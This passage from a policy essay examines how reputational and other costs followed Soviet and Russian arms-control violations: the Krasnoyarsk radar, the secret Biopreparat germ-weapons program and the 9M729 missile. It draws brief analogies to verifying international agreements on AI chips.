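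The third explanation is that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy as a whole. At the Wyoming meeting, the Soviets stopped insisting that START depend on limits to American missile defenses. They also eased their demands on sea-launched cruise missiles and softened their objections to testing defensive weapons in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that American officials seemed surprised by how much they were offered. A month later, Shevardnadze condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech in which he admitted the radar violation. The Soviet government was conceding so much else that it may not have needed a special reason to concede the radar.

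Yet Gorbachev had been in power for four and a half years by then, and had personally denied any violation for part of that time. A new leader was clearly not enough by itself.

The documents best fit a combination of the second and third explanations. Gorbachev valued START because he wanted to end the arms race, and this gave force to an American threat that a government less interested in the treaty could have ignored. How much each contributed is uncertain, because none of these papers records the 1989 decision.

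Concern for reputation probably influenced the Soviet decision to admit the violation more than the decision to demolish the radar. The Americans had asked the Soviets to tear down the radar but had not made a public admission of guilt a condition for START. Shevardnadze could have announced the demolition as a goodwill gesture. By calling the radar a violation, he separated Gorbachev's government from Leonid Brezhnev's, which had started the project. That was useful abroad, and also at home, where Gorbachev needed to show that things were changing.

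### Whether the admission restored trust

American officials welcomed Shevardnadze's words, and The Christian Science Monitor wrote that they removed a major argument for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Others became more suspicious because the admission proved that years of confident denials had been false. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1989) listed the radar among things Moscow had long denied and now admitted. He demanded that it also admit to working on its own strategic missile defense.

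The admission was also not entirely candid. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to sort out the matter and that learning the whole truth took time. Hoffman calls this dubious, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed the memo about trading away the radar. Katayev had written his note almost a year before the memo. During the same years the Soviet Union was hiding a large biological weapons program, so foreign governments would have been badly mistaken to take the speech as a sign of general honesty about weapons.

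At most, the admission and the demolition removed an obstacle to START, a treaty that both sides wanted and intended to verify. The treaty is not evidence that the United States had come to trust Soviet promises. At the Wyoming meeting, the two governments still disagreed widely about parts of its verification, and they agreed to try out inspection methods before the treaty was finished.

### A violation that could be undone

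The radar was an unusually easy violation to expose and correct. It was too big to hide and could not be moved. Nobody could plausibly claim a private company had built it, so the Soviet government was clearly responsible, and its officials could only argue about the radar's purpose. The 1987 visit added little to the American case. Shultz said the photographs confirmed what his government already knew.

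The remedy was just as clear, because the Americans could list the structures that had to go and watch their removal from above. The buildings were still empty when the visitors filmed them, so the Soviet Union had spent a lot of money but did not yet have any warning of an attack. Dismantling the radar meant giving up whatever it would have gained by cheating. In the condition for compliance set out earlier, the violator keeps its gain, G, after exposure, but at Krasnoyarsk the Soviet Union did not. This made a Soviet concession much easier for the Americans to accept, and easier for them to verify.

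Tampering with AI chips would be harder to reverse. A government could hand over the tampered chips or let inspectors destroy them, but it might already have used them to train a powerful model, which it could copy and store anywhere. Other governments could not use satellite photographs to confirm that every copy had been deleted.

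## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1972 to 1992

In October 1989, when Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated a treaty, the Soviet Union was also running a secret biological weapons program in violation of another treaty. For about ten years, the United States had accused it of running such a program, but the accusation was disputed. Two governments then privately obtained strong evidence of the program, and in 1992 a Russian president admitted it.

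### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also applies the ban to weapons for delivering them. Article II requires members to destroy any banned germs, toxins and weapons they already have or convert them to peaceful use.

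The ban therefore depends largely on purpose. A laboratory may keep plague bacteria to test a vaccine, and tanks that grow vaccine can also grow anthrax. As with the radar, a government caught with the equipment could still dispute what it was for.

The Convention also has no inspection system. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the 1990s members tried to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, and Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin endorsed the effort in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (American Presidency Project, 1998). The US government rejected the draft in 2001, mainly because it doubted that the measures would catch cheaters. Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* called it "very close to actual irony" that the US was accusing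 Russia of cheating at the time.

### Biopreparat

In 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the Convention, General V.I. Ogarkov set up a network of institutes to continue the weapons research, according to The Spectator (1993). The network, called Biopreparat, posed as a civilian organization. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. One of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, stood ready to make tons of anthrax if ordered. A small directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military's part of the program.

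Civilian institutions made good cover because they did legitimate work. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes an earlier Soviet biodefense program, Problem 5, which drew on a large network of civilian plague-control institutes.

Secrecy also limited what many of the program's own scientists knew about it. In 1975, Vladimir Pasechnik accepted an offer to head a new institute in Leningrad. According to his account in The Spectator, nobody told him directly why the institute existed, and he learned only after leaving the country that its work broke a treaty.

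Foreign visitors had even less information. In early October 1989, American scientists met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss biological weapons control, then toured the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Pasechnik, whose institute was in the same city, defected later that month.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from sick cows (Paul Josephson, *The Kremlin’s problem with plague is nothing new*, Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980.

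Many Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock, and farm animals near the city had died of it. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented a detailed account of the outbreak, with autopsy pictures. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a prominent opponent of biological weapons, was among those who considered it credible.

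In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain," in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others examined samples of the yellow spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. That probably made the American accusation about Sverdlovsk less persuasive too, as Chaudoin and Lim's model would predict.

Meselson got a chance to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so in 1992 and 1993 his team worked from a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with survivors and relatives. They mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the wind direction on April 2.

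Meselson and colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax spores had escaped from the laboratory into the air. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB. The pattern of damage in the samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten infected meat.

The question had taken 15 years to settle, though investigators with free access might have settled it in weeks. The map also could not show what the anthrax was for. An accident at a vaccine laboratory might have looked much the same, so proving a violation required someone who knew the program from inside.

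### The defector and the private protests

After Pasechnik reached Britain in late October 1989, he told the British about the size of Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs, and they quietly told the Americans. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of internal Soviet papers that show how Moscow responded.

Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal. In December 1989 they decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes, although they hinted in the memo recording the decision that the military compound might be involved. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the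 country had never had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, who had also handled the radar talks, withdrew the proposal the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording."

Yazov's objection suggests that concern about credibility can lead a government to keep lying. Each denial made a later admission more damaging, because the government would be admitting to the lies as well as the weapons.

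The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a very selective history of the program. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their own president. How much Gorbachev had known before then is unclear.

Secretary of State Baker raised the matter with Shevardnadze in a limousine two days later, with only interpreters present. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." President Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it at Camp David on June 2, and in July Baker handed over another paper. Officials in Moscow then met twice to draft Shevardnadze's answer, which he gave on August 1: "We have no biological weapons." Only nine months earlier, he had cited the Krasnoyarsk radar as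 an example of how the new leadership admitted mistakes.

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991. They left more suspicious than they had arrived.

### Why the proof stayed private

The US government had reported the Soviet violation to Congress and the public every year since 1984, as a State Department spokesman noted in a briefing covered in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992). But the US and British governments withheld Pasechnik's evidence, which could have turned a familiar Cold War accusation into a scandal.

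The Soviet papers do not show why the two governments did so. The most direct explanation comes from an unnamed senior American official quoted in *Planning a Plague*, a magazine article from about 1993. The official said the two governments had told Gorbachev they had "no desire to embarrass him" and only wanted the program to end. This is weak evidence, since the official was speaking after the fact and had reason to make the decision look sensible.

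Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, and the pressing subjects included Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position at home. This timing supports the view that Bush stayed silent for diplomatic reasons. Governments often withhold intelligence to protect a source, but that reason was weaker here than usual, because Moscow already knew that Pasechnik had defected and what he could reveal.

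Other agreements went ahead in the meantime. At the Washington summit, which began on May 31, 1990, Bush and Gorbachev signed agreements on trade and on destroying most of their chemical weapons. They also issued a statement against the spread of dangerous weapons, printed in the IAEA's *Texts of Joint USA-USSR Statements Following the Summit Meeting in Washington, D.C* (1990). Its opening sentence mentioned nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, but not biological weapons. The treaty settling Germany's status was signed that September, a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in November, and START the next July.

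The United States had refused to conclude START because of the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, yet it signed the treaty while it believed that the Soviet Union was running a huge germ-weapons program and lying about it. Publicity probably explains some of the difference. Retreating from the public demand over the radar would have been embarrassing, whereas few people knew enough about Biopreparat to ask for a similar condition. But by 1990 the United States also wanted much more from the Soviet Union than it had in 1988, and it might have signed even if the evidence had been public.

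Inspectors could check compliance with START and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, so other states could sign them without trusting Moscow much. Damage to the Soviet Union's reputation might have appeared only in agreements that depended on Moscow's word.

### Yeltsin's admission and the 1992 agreement

Boris Yeltsin took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. On April 11, 1992, he confirmed that the Soviet program had existed and ordered an end to it. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Yeltsin led a new government, but he had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the deaths occurred in 1979.

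American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow in September 1992 to discuss what Russia had done about the program. According to their joint statement, held in the Federation of American Scientists' collection, the Russian side said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing facility, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 percent. Yeltsin had also ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's former institute and invited foreign experts to join it.

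The three governments agreed that British and American teams could visit non-military biological sites in Russia, with comparable visits to British and American sites to follow. They put off the harder question of military sites. According to a US report on the agreement, working groups would discuss visits to those sites "on a reciprocal basis," with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews.

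A British minister told Parliament that British and American teams had visited five non-military sites between November 1992 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). A later answer in Hansard gave the number as four and listed only visits in October 1993 and January 1994, and may have left out the first visit, in November 1992. Neither answer records a visit after January 1994, although another minister said in November 1994 that discussions were continuing.

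The talks broke down over military sites. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, later described a long dispute over the terms of access and which Western facilities Russia could see in return. The principle of reciprocity, which sounded fair in 1992, gave the Russian military a way to refuse. Any demand to see a Russian base invited a matching demand that the British or Americans might not want to grant. The United States and Britain could have threatened to withhold aid or other agreements, but they also wanted the aid and agreements to go ahead.

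The promised reform of the Russian military also changed little. In September 1992, Russia told its visitors that it had dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible for the offensive program and created a new one for defense. Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneev, who had headed the old department, ran its renamed and little-changed successor until the end of 2000, according to *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021).

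### Whether the admission cost Russia anything

Few, if any, governments seem to have refused Russia an agreement because of what Yeltsin had admitted. In their June 1992 *Joint Statement on Chemical Weapons*, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bush and Yeltsin called for talks on a worldwide chemical weapons ban to conclude soon. They also agreed on the outline of START II, a treaty to further cut nuclear arsenals, and signed it in January 1993. Russia and most of the world's other governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that same month.

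Russia also received considerable aid. In April 1992, ten days before Yeltsin's decree, Western governments announced a $24 billion package. The United States was already paying to dismantle former Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar program. In September the German news agency DPA reported an offer to help Russia destroy its chemical weapons, in an item indexed by JPRS (1992), a US government translation service. The September statement on biological weapons also proposed seeking investment to convert the old weapons plants.

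Western governments gave this aid mostly because they feared economic collapse in Russia and the loss of control over nuclear weapons. They would have had those fears whatever Yeltsin said about anthrax, so the aid was not a reward for honesty.

The September agreement is the closest thing to a reputational cost in the strict sense. The Convention required no inspections, but after the admission Britain and the United States no longer accepted a promise alone and asked for visits. Russia therefore had to accept harder terms than other members. The added burden was modest, since Britain and the United States had to open their own sites too and never obtained regular access to Russia's military sites.

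Russia faced a clearer penalty in 2002. The law behind the Nunn-Lugar program required the president to certify that countries receiving money were committed to obeying arms-control agreements. That year the administration of George W. Bush declined to certify Russia, citing doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stopped. Within months Congress allowed a waiver, and funding resumed. Withholding the money had left dangerous weapons in place, which harmed the United States as well as Russia. The suspension was also closer to a linkage penalty than a reputational cost, because its aim was to make Russia disclose more.

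One possible explanation for the mild response is that foreign governments did not blame Yeltsin's new government for its predecessor's conduct, as Brewster's theory would predict. Yeltsin's willingness to admit the program gave them some reason to treat him differently. The friendly tone began before the public admission. In January 1992, Britain and Russia announced that they were "opening a new page in their relations" (*Mr Major’s Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation*, 1992, John Major Archive).

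But the change of government cannot explain why the United States and Britain had been nearly as mild with Gorbachev, whose government was still running the program and denying it. Gorbachev and Yeltsin were both cooperating on matters that Western governments cared about more, and both seemed likely to be replaced by someone worse. This explanation covers the whole period from 1989 to 1992, though the new government probably made a mild response easier to defend in public.

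The Soviet case does not show what happens when the public has conclusive proof against a government that is still in power and still denying everything. While the violation was only suspected, the Soviet government could deny it and be widely believed. When Pasechnik supplied strong proof, only two governments and a small number of officials could act on it, and the rest of the world had no new reason to change its opinion of Moscow. By the time everyone knew, the government that had built the program was gone. Inspectors who published photographs of tampered AI chips might create the situation missing from the Soviet case, so the small penalties of the early 1990s may be a poor guide to what would follow.

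### Accusations since 1992

The US government does not believe that the program ended. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department (2025) found that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating Articles I and II of the Convention. It said that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and was modernizing old weapons facilities, including a military institute at Sergiyev Posad. It also accused Russia of filing incomplete and misleading declarations since Yeltsin's announcement. The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024. In May of that year, the United States sanctioned Russian organizations it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

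The public version of the report gives little evidence that an outsider could check. Renovating a laboratory is legal, and the same building could be used for defensive or offensive work. In September 2026 RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* added some detail, linking a closed island facility to an institute accused of developing biological weapons.

Russia denies the charge. When the State Department made similar findings in 2021, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman called them "blatantly false accusations" made without conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

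Russian officials also accuse other countries. In 1998 Yevstigneev, the general who had run the Soviet military program, revived an old story that a foreign military laboratory had created AIDS. In June 2026 the Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine did military work, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Sputnik reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in September that several countries' military biological activities abroad raised serious questions, and that he called for a mechanism under the Convention to review research.

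The old lies still affect how people interpret new events. On October 2, 2026, a researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died after reportedly dropping a test tube. Russian officials denied a laboratory accident and blamed pneumonia of unknown origin, according to CBS News' *Russia plays down plague fears and denies lab accident* (2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Moscow should share more information. Josephson compared the official response to the one at Sverdlovsk, although he found no evidence that the institute had ever worked on offensive weapons. Studying plague is legal, and the disease occurs naturally in Siberia. People might have believed the denial more readily if Russia had a better record.

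## Russia's 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Less than twenty years later, according to US intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia has never admitted this, and Vladimir Putin has led the country for nearly the whole period. The case therefore comes closer than the Soviet ones to showing what happens when others publicly accuse a government that stays in power and keeps denying the charge.

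### What the treaty banned

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometers. It could reach most NATO countries but not the United States, and some allied leaders doubted that Washington would risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to put new American missiles in Western Europe while offering talks on limiting such weapons.

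The INF Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. It also banned their launchers. The treaty covered both ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets after a short burn, and cruise missiles, which fly there under jet power. Missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal.

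The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. After the treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

### How two legal tests could hide an illegal missile

The treaty allowed a country to test a missile on land to a banned range if it used a fixed launcher and intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. The November 2018 US statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia abused this exception.

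Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometers. An observer could have mistaken the first tests for those of a naval missile and the second for those of a legal short-range army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia was also testing legal cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it probably expected those tests to help hide the violation.

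Suppose American sensors had recorded a 2,000-kilometer flight in March and a 450-kilometer flight in October. The flights would prove a violation only if the United States could also show that both missiles were the same type. Doing so publicly might require releasing intercepted flight data, which would reveal to Russia what the Americans could intercept. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this complexity partly explained why the Obama administration had not released conclusive evidence earlier.

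Even in 2018, Coats gave no dates or exact distances for the tests. The American case was partly circumstantial. A later US compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, cited Russia's earlier overtures against the treaty, its failure to explain the fixed-launcher tests and its general secrecy as context for the violation.

Russia may have used a similar method with a ballistic missile. In 2012 it tested the RS-26 to more than 5,500 kilometers, which made the missile a legal intercontinental one, and then tested it at least three times to much shorter distances. Weaver (2026) says in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* that these tests raised the question of whether the missile was really meant to hit targets at the ranges the INF Treaty covered.

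### The accusation and the changing denial

US officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, and raised it with Russia in 2013. In July 2014, the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not name the missile or cite any evidence.

Russia denied the allegation, accused the United States of violations of its own, and asked for more information. Coats interpreted these requests as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The United States eventually gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved, and Russia's designation for the launch vehicle. Moscow therefore knew much more about the American case than the foreign public that was supposed to judge it.

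Early in 2017 the press reported that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. That November Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly identified it as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. This led Russian officials to acknowledge for the first time that the missile existed, but they denied that it had a range banned by the treaty.

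In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation, but also China, which had never joined and was building missiles with ranges the treaty banned. A month later Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications." He said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometers in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

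On December 4 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Talks in Geneva in January failed. On January 23, 2019, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists in Moscow. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a legal missile, the 9M728, only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. The United States and its NATO allies did not attend. American officials argued, reasonably, that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile would fly.

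The United States and Russia suspended the treaty on February 2, and it ended on August 2, six months after the formal American notice of withdrawal.

### What the allies believed

The allies were slow to endorse the accusation. At their summit in July 2018, four years after it was made public, NATO leaders said only that a violation was the most plausible explanation, since Russia had given no credible answer. In the last week of November, Coats described the tests in public and traveled to Brussels to brief allied defense and intelligence officials, as AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018) reported. On December 4, NATO's foreign ministers jointly concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

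The briefings may have convinced some of the doubters, but by then the allies had another reason to endorse the charge. Before October, doing so might have helped Americans who wanted to leave the treaty. After Trump announced the withdrawal, withholding support would have done little to save the treaty, and a public split would have let Russia put all the blame on Washington.

Russia's main counter-charge concerned the Mk-41 launchers that the United States used for defensive interceptors at a base in Romania. The same type of launcher fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and Russia argued that the launchers in Romania could fire them too, which would make them illegal. According to press reports, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans demonstrated that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that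 Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment.

The offer could have sounded fair to anyone who had not seen the intelligence, but NATO still sided with Washington. Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania was not absurd. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the US Army's newer Typhon system, which can fire Tomahawks from the ground, uses a variant of the Mk-41. That does not show that the launchers in Romania could also have fired Tomahawks, and the 9M729 would still have been illegal even if they could.

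The allies agreed that Russia was guilty but were unwilling to do much about it. In June 2019 NATO defense ministers said they would consider exercises, surveillance, air and missile defenses and conventional weapons, but that the alliance did not want an arms race and had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Several US senators had already introduced a bill to withhold money for a new missile until the administration named an ally formally willing to host it, evidently because they doubted that it could find one.

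### Evidence that arrived after the treaty ended

Russia's display in Moscow later helped an outside analyst, Fabian Hoffmann, argue that the missile was illegal. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, he estimated its range from dimensions that Russian officials and state media had published. The missile was supposedly 6.73 meters long and 51.3 centimeters across. After subtracting space for other parts, he calculated that it could hold 0.433 cubic meters of fuel, or about 407 kilograms.

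At cruising speed, the engine would probably run at about 60 percent of its full thrust and burn 188 kilograms an hour. The missile could then stay in the air for

407 / 188 ≈ 2.16 hours,

and at 800 kilometers an hour it would cover about 1,728 kilometers.

Some of these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for Russia's claim to be true. A 500-kilometer flight at the same speed would need only about 118 kilograms of fuel, less than a third of what Hoffmann thinks the missile can hold.

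Hoffmann accepts that, by the same calculation, the 9M728, which is only 53 centimeters shorter, could probably also fly more than 500 kilometers. Yet the United States never accused Russia of violating the treaty with that missile. Either Russia had a second illegal missile or the method produces false positives too easily. The calculation supports the American charge about the 9M729 but could not have replaced the evidence from the tests.

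Stronger physical evidence came from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted a senior Ukrainian official as saying Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and twice in 2022. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers on October 5. That day an attack killed four people in Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. Two fragments in photographs of the debris were marked 9M729, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar who examined the pictures, thought the parts were consistent with the missile.

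A 1,200-kilometer flight would be more than twice the range Russia had claimed for the 9M729, although Russia could have improved the missile since 2019 and Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicizing such a flight. The Kremlin's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied the report and referred journalists to the Defense Ministry, according to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025).

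This evidence had little chance of damaging Russia's reputation further. The treaty was gone, NATO had reached its conclusion seven years earlier, and bombing a neighbor's cities was hurting Russia's image more than violating a range limit. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv at OSCE* reported that a Ukrainian diplomat asked members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to go beyond "expressing concern" and tighten sanctions.

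### Sanctions and new missiles

The direct penalties for the violation were light at first. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against the organizations that developed and made the 9M729. These were minor compared with the sanctions Western governments had imposed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The administration also began research on an American ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test or build one. Congress required a program to develop the missile and authorized $58 million for defenses and other weapons to counter Russia's missile.

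The administration said it would end both the economic and the military measures if Russia returned to compliance. It would have had no reason to promise this if it had imposed them only because it trusted Russia less, so the measures were retaliation rather than reputational costs.

The military response intensified after the treaty ended. The US Army took Typhon to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. A 2024 US-German agreement provided for American Typhon units in Germany, and in July 2025 the German defense minister said Berlin also wanted to buy launchers. By February 2026 American missiles of the once-banned ranges were close to deployment, according to Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control. Russia could therefore face the kind of weapon the treaty had kept out of Europe for three decades.

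Some of this would probably have happened without the 9M729. Trump's complaint about China had nothing to do with Russian cheating, and Typhon's first foreign deployment was to Asia. Germany's interest in long-range missiles in 2025 came at least as much from the war in Ukraine as from a violation that began two decades earlier.

Russia kept the 9M729. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Russia had four battalions equipped with the missile, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks it may since have added a fifth. Coats believed Russia had wanted to hold the United States to the treaty while secretly breaking it. Exposure ended that advantage but left Russia about where it would have been if the treaty had never existed, the weak penalty Iklé complained about in 1961. Coats also thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty. If so, the American withdrawal gave Russia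 what it wanted and let it blame Washington for the treaty's end.

How much Russia gained is also disputed. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage." If Mattis was right, the expectation of even a modest penalty might have deterred Russia.

### The extension of New START

In February 2021, eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. That treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The United States still maintained that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, which Russia denied.

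The New START extension is strong evidence against the idea that a great power caught cheating on one arms treaty becomes an unacceptable partner in others. The two treaties were closely related, and members of Congress had urged the Obama administration not to negotiate further nuclear reductions until Russia complied with the INF Treaty. But New START included inspections and data exchanges, so the United States was not relying on Russia's word. The extension also kept the existing terms and used an option already in the treaty, so it was an easier test of trust than negotiating a new agreement would have been.

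American demands for a tougher successor to New START cannot be attributed to reputational damage from the 9M729. In talks in 2020 and 2021, American officials wanted future limits to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not. Such limits would probably require more intrusive inspections. But the Senate had already called for limits on those weapons in 2010, before the American government publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty.

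The United States was still willing to negotiate over the same class of missiles. After the American withdrawal from the treaty, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments rejected the offer almost at once because they believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections. Americans could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in return Russians could check the launchers in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 Washington had indicated that it would discuss new limits on such missiles and ways to verify them.

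NATO's rejection of Russia's proposed moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles comes closer to a reputational cost. The offer required the allies to trust Russia about a missile it had apparently been lying about for years. But their stated objection was that Russia had already deployed the missiles it was promising not to deploy, and a government with a perfect compliance record would have met the same objection if it had made the offer after deploying them.

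### Lost trust or the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did far more to end arms-control talks than the missile had. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that a U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue, begun in 2021 to prepare for future agreements, ended after the invasion. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He cited both Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine and British and French nuclear weapons. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits but stopped the data exchanges and on-site inspections.

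The timing helps to roughly separate the effect of distrust over the 9M729 from that of the invasion of Ukraine. For more than seven years after the public accusation, the United States and Russia kept talking, continued New START inspections for most of that time, and extended New START. The talks stopped within months of the 2022 invasion. If distrust over the missile had been the main obstacle, they should have stopped around 2018, when the NATO allies accepted the charge, or in 2019, when the INF Treaty ended.

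The violation's effect on Russia's reputation is also hard to isolate in the years before 2022, because Russia had seized Crimea only a few months before the State Department made its accusation in July 2014. Any cooling in relations over the following years could have come from either event, and most of it probably came from Crimea. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a missile that could reach most of Europe looked more threatening to other governments, even though the violation itself had not changed.

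Russia gave up its moratorium in August 2025. Its Foreign Ministry cited American missile deployments in the Philippines and Australia, and the Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025) noted that tensions over Ukraine were rising again. Ukraine dates the first of the 2025 strikes with the 9M729 to August 21, a little over two weeks after the moratorium ended. By then, Russia had also started mass-producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that the Pentagon says derives from the RS-26.

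### The expiry of New START

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. Trump first called the offer a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Foreign Minister Lavrov told the Russian parliament six days later that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

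DiNanno explained the American position to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the day after New START expired, in his *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026). He quoted Iklé's 1961 article on the importance of what happens after detection, and said Trump had left the INF Treaty because Russian violations had put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. He gave "serial Russian violations" as one reason for wanting a new kind of agreement, but spent much more time on China's growing arsenal and the Russian weapons that New START did not cover.

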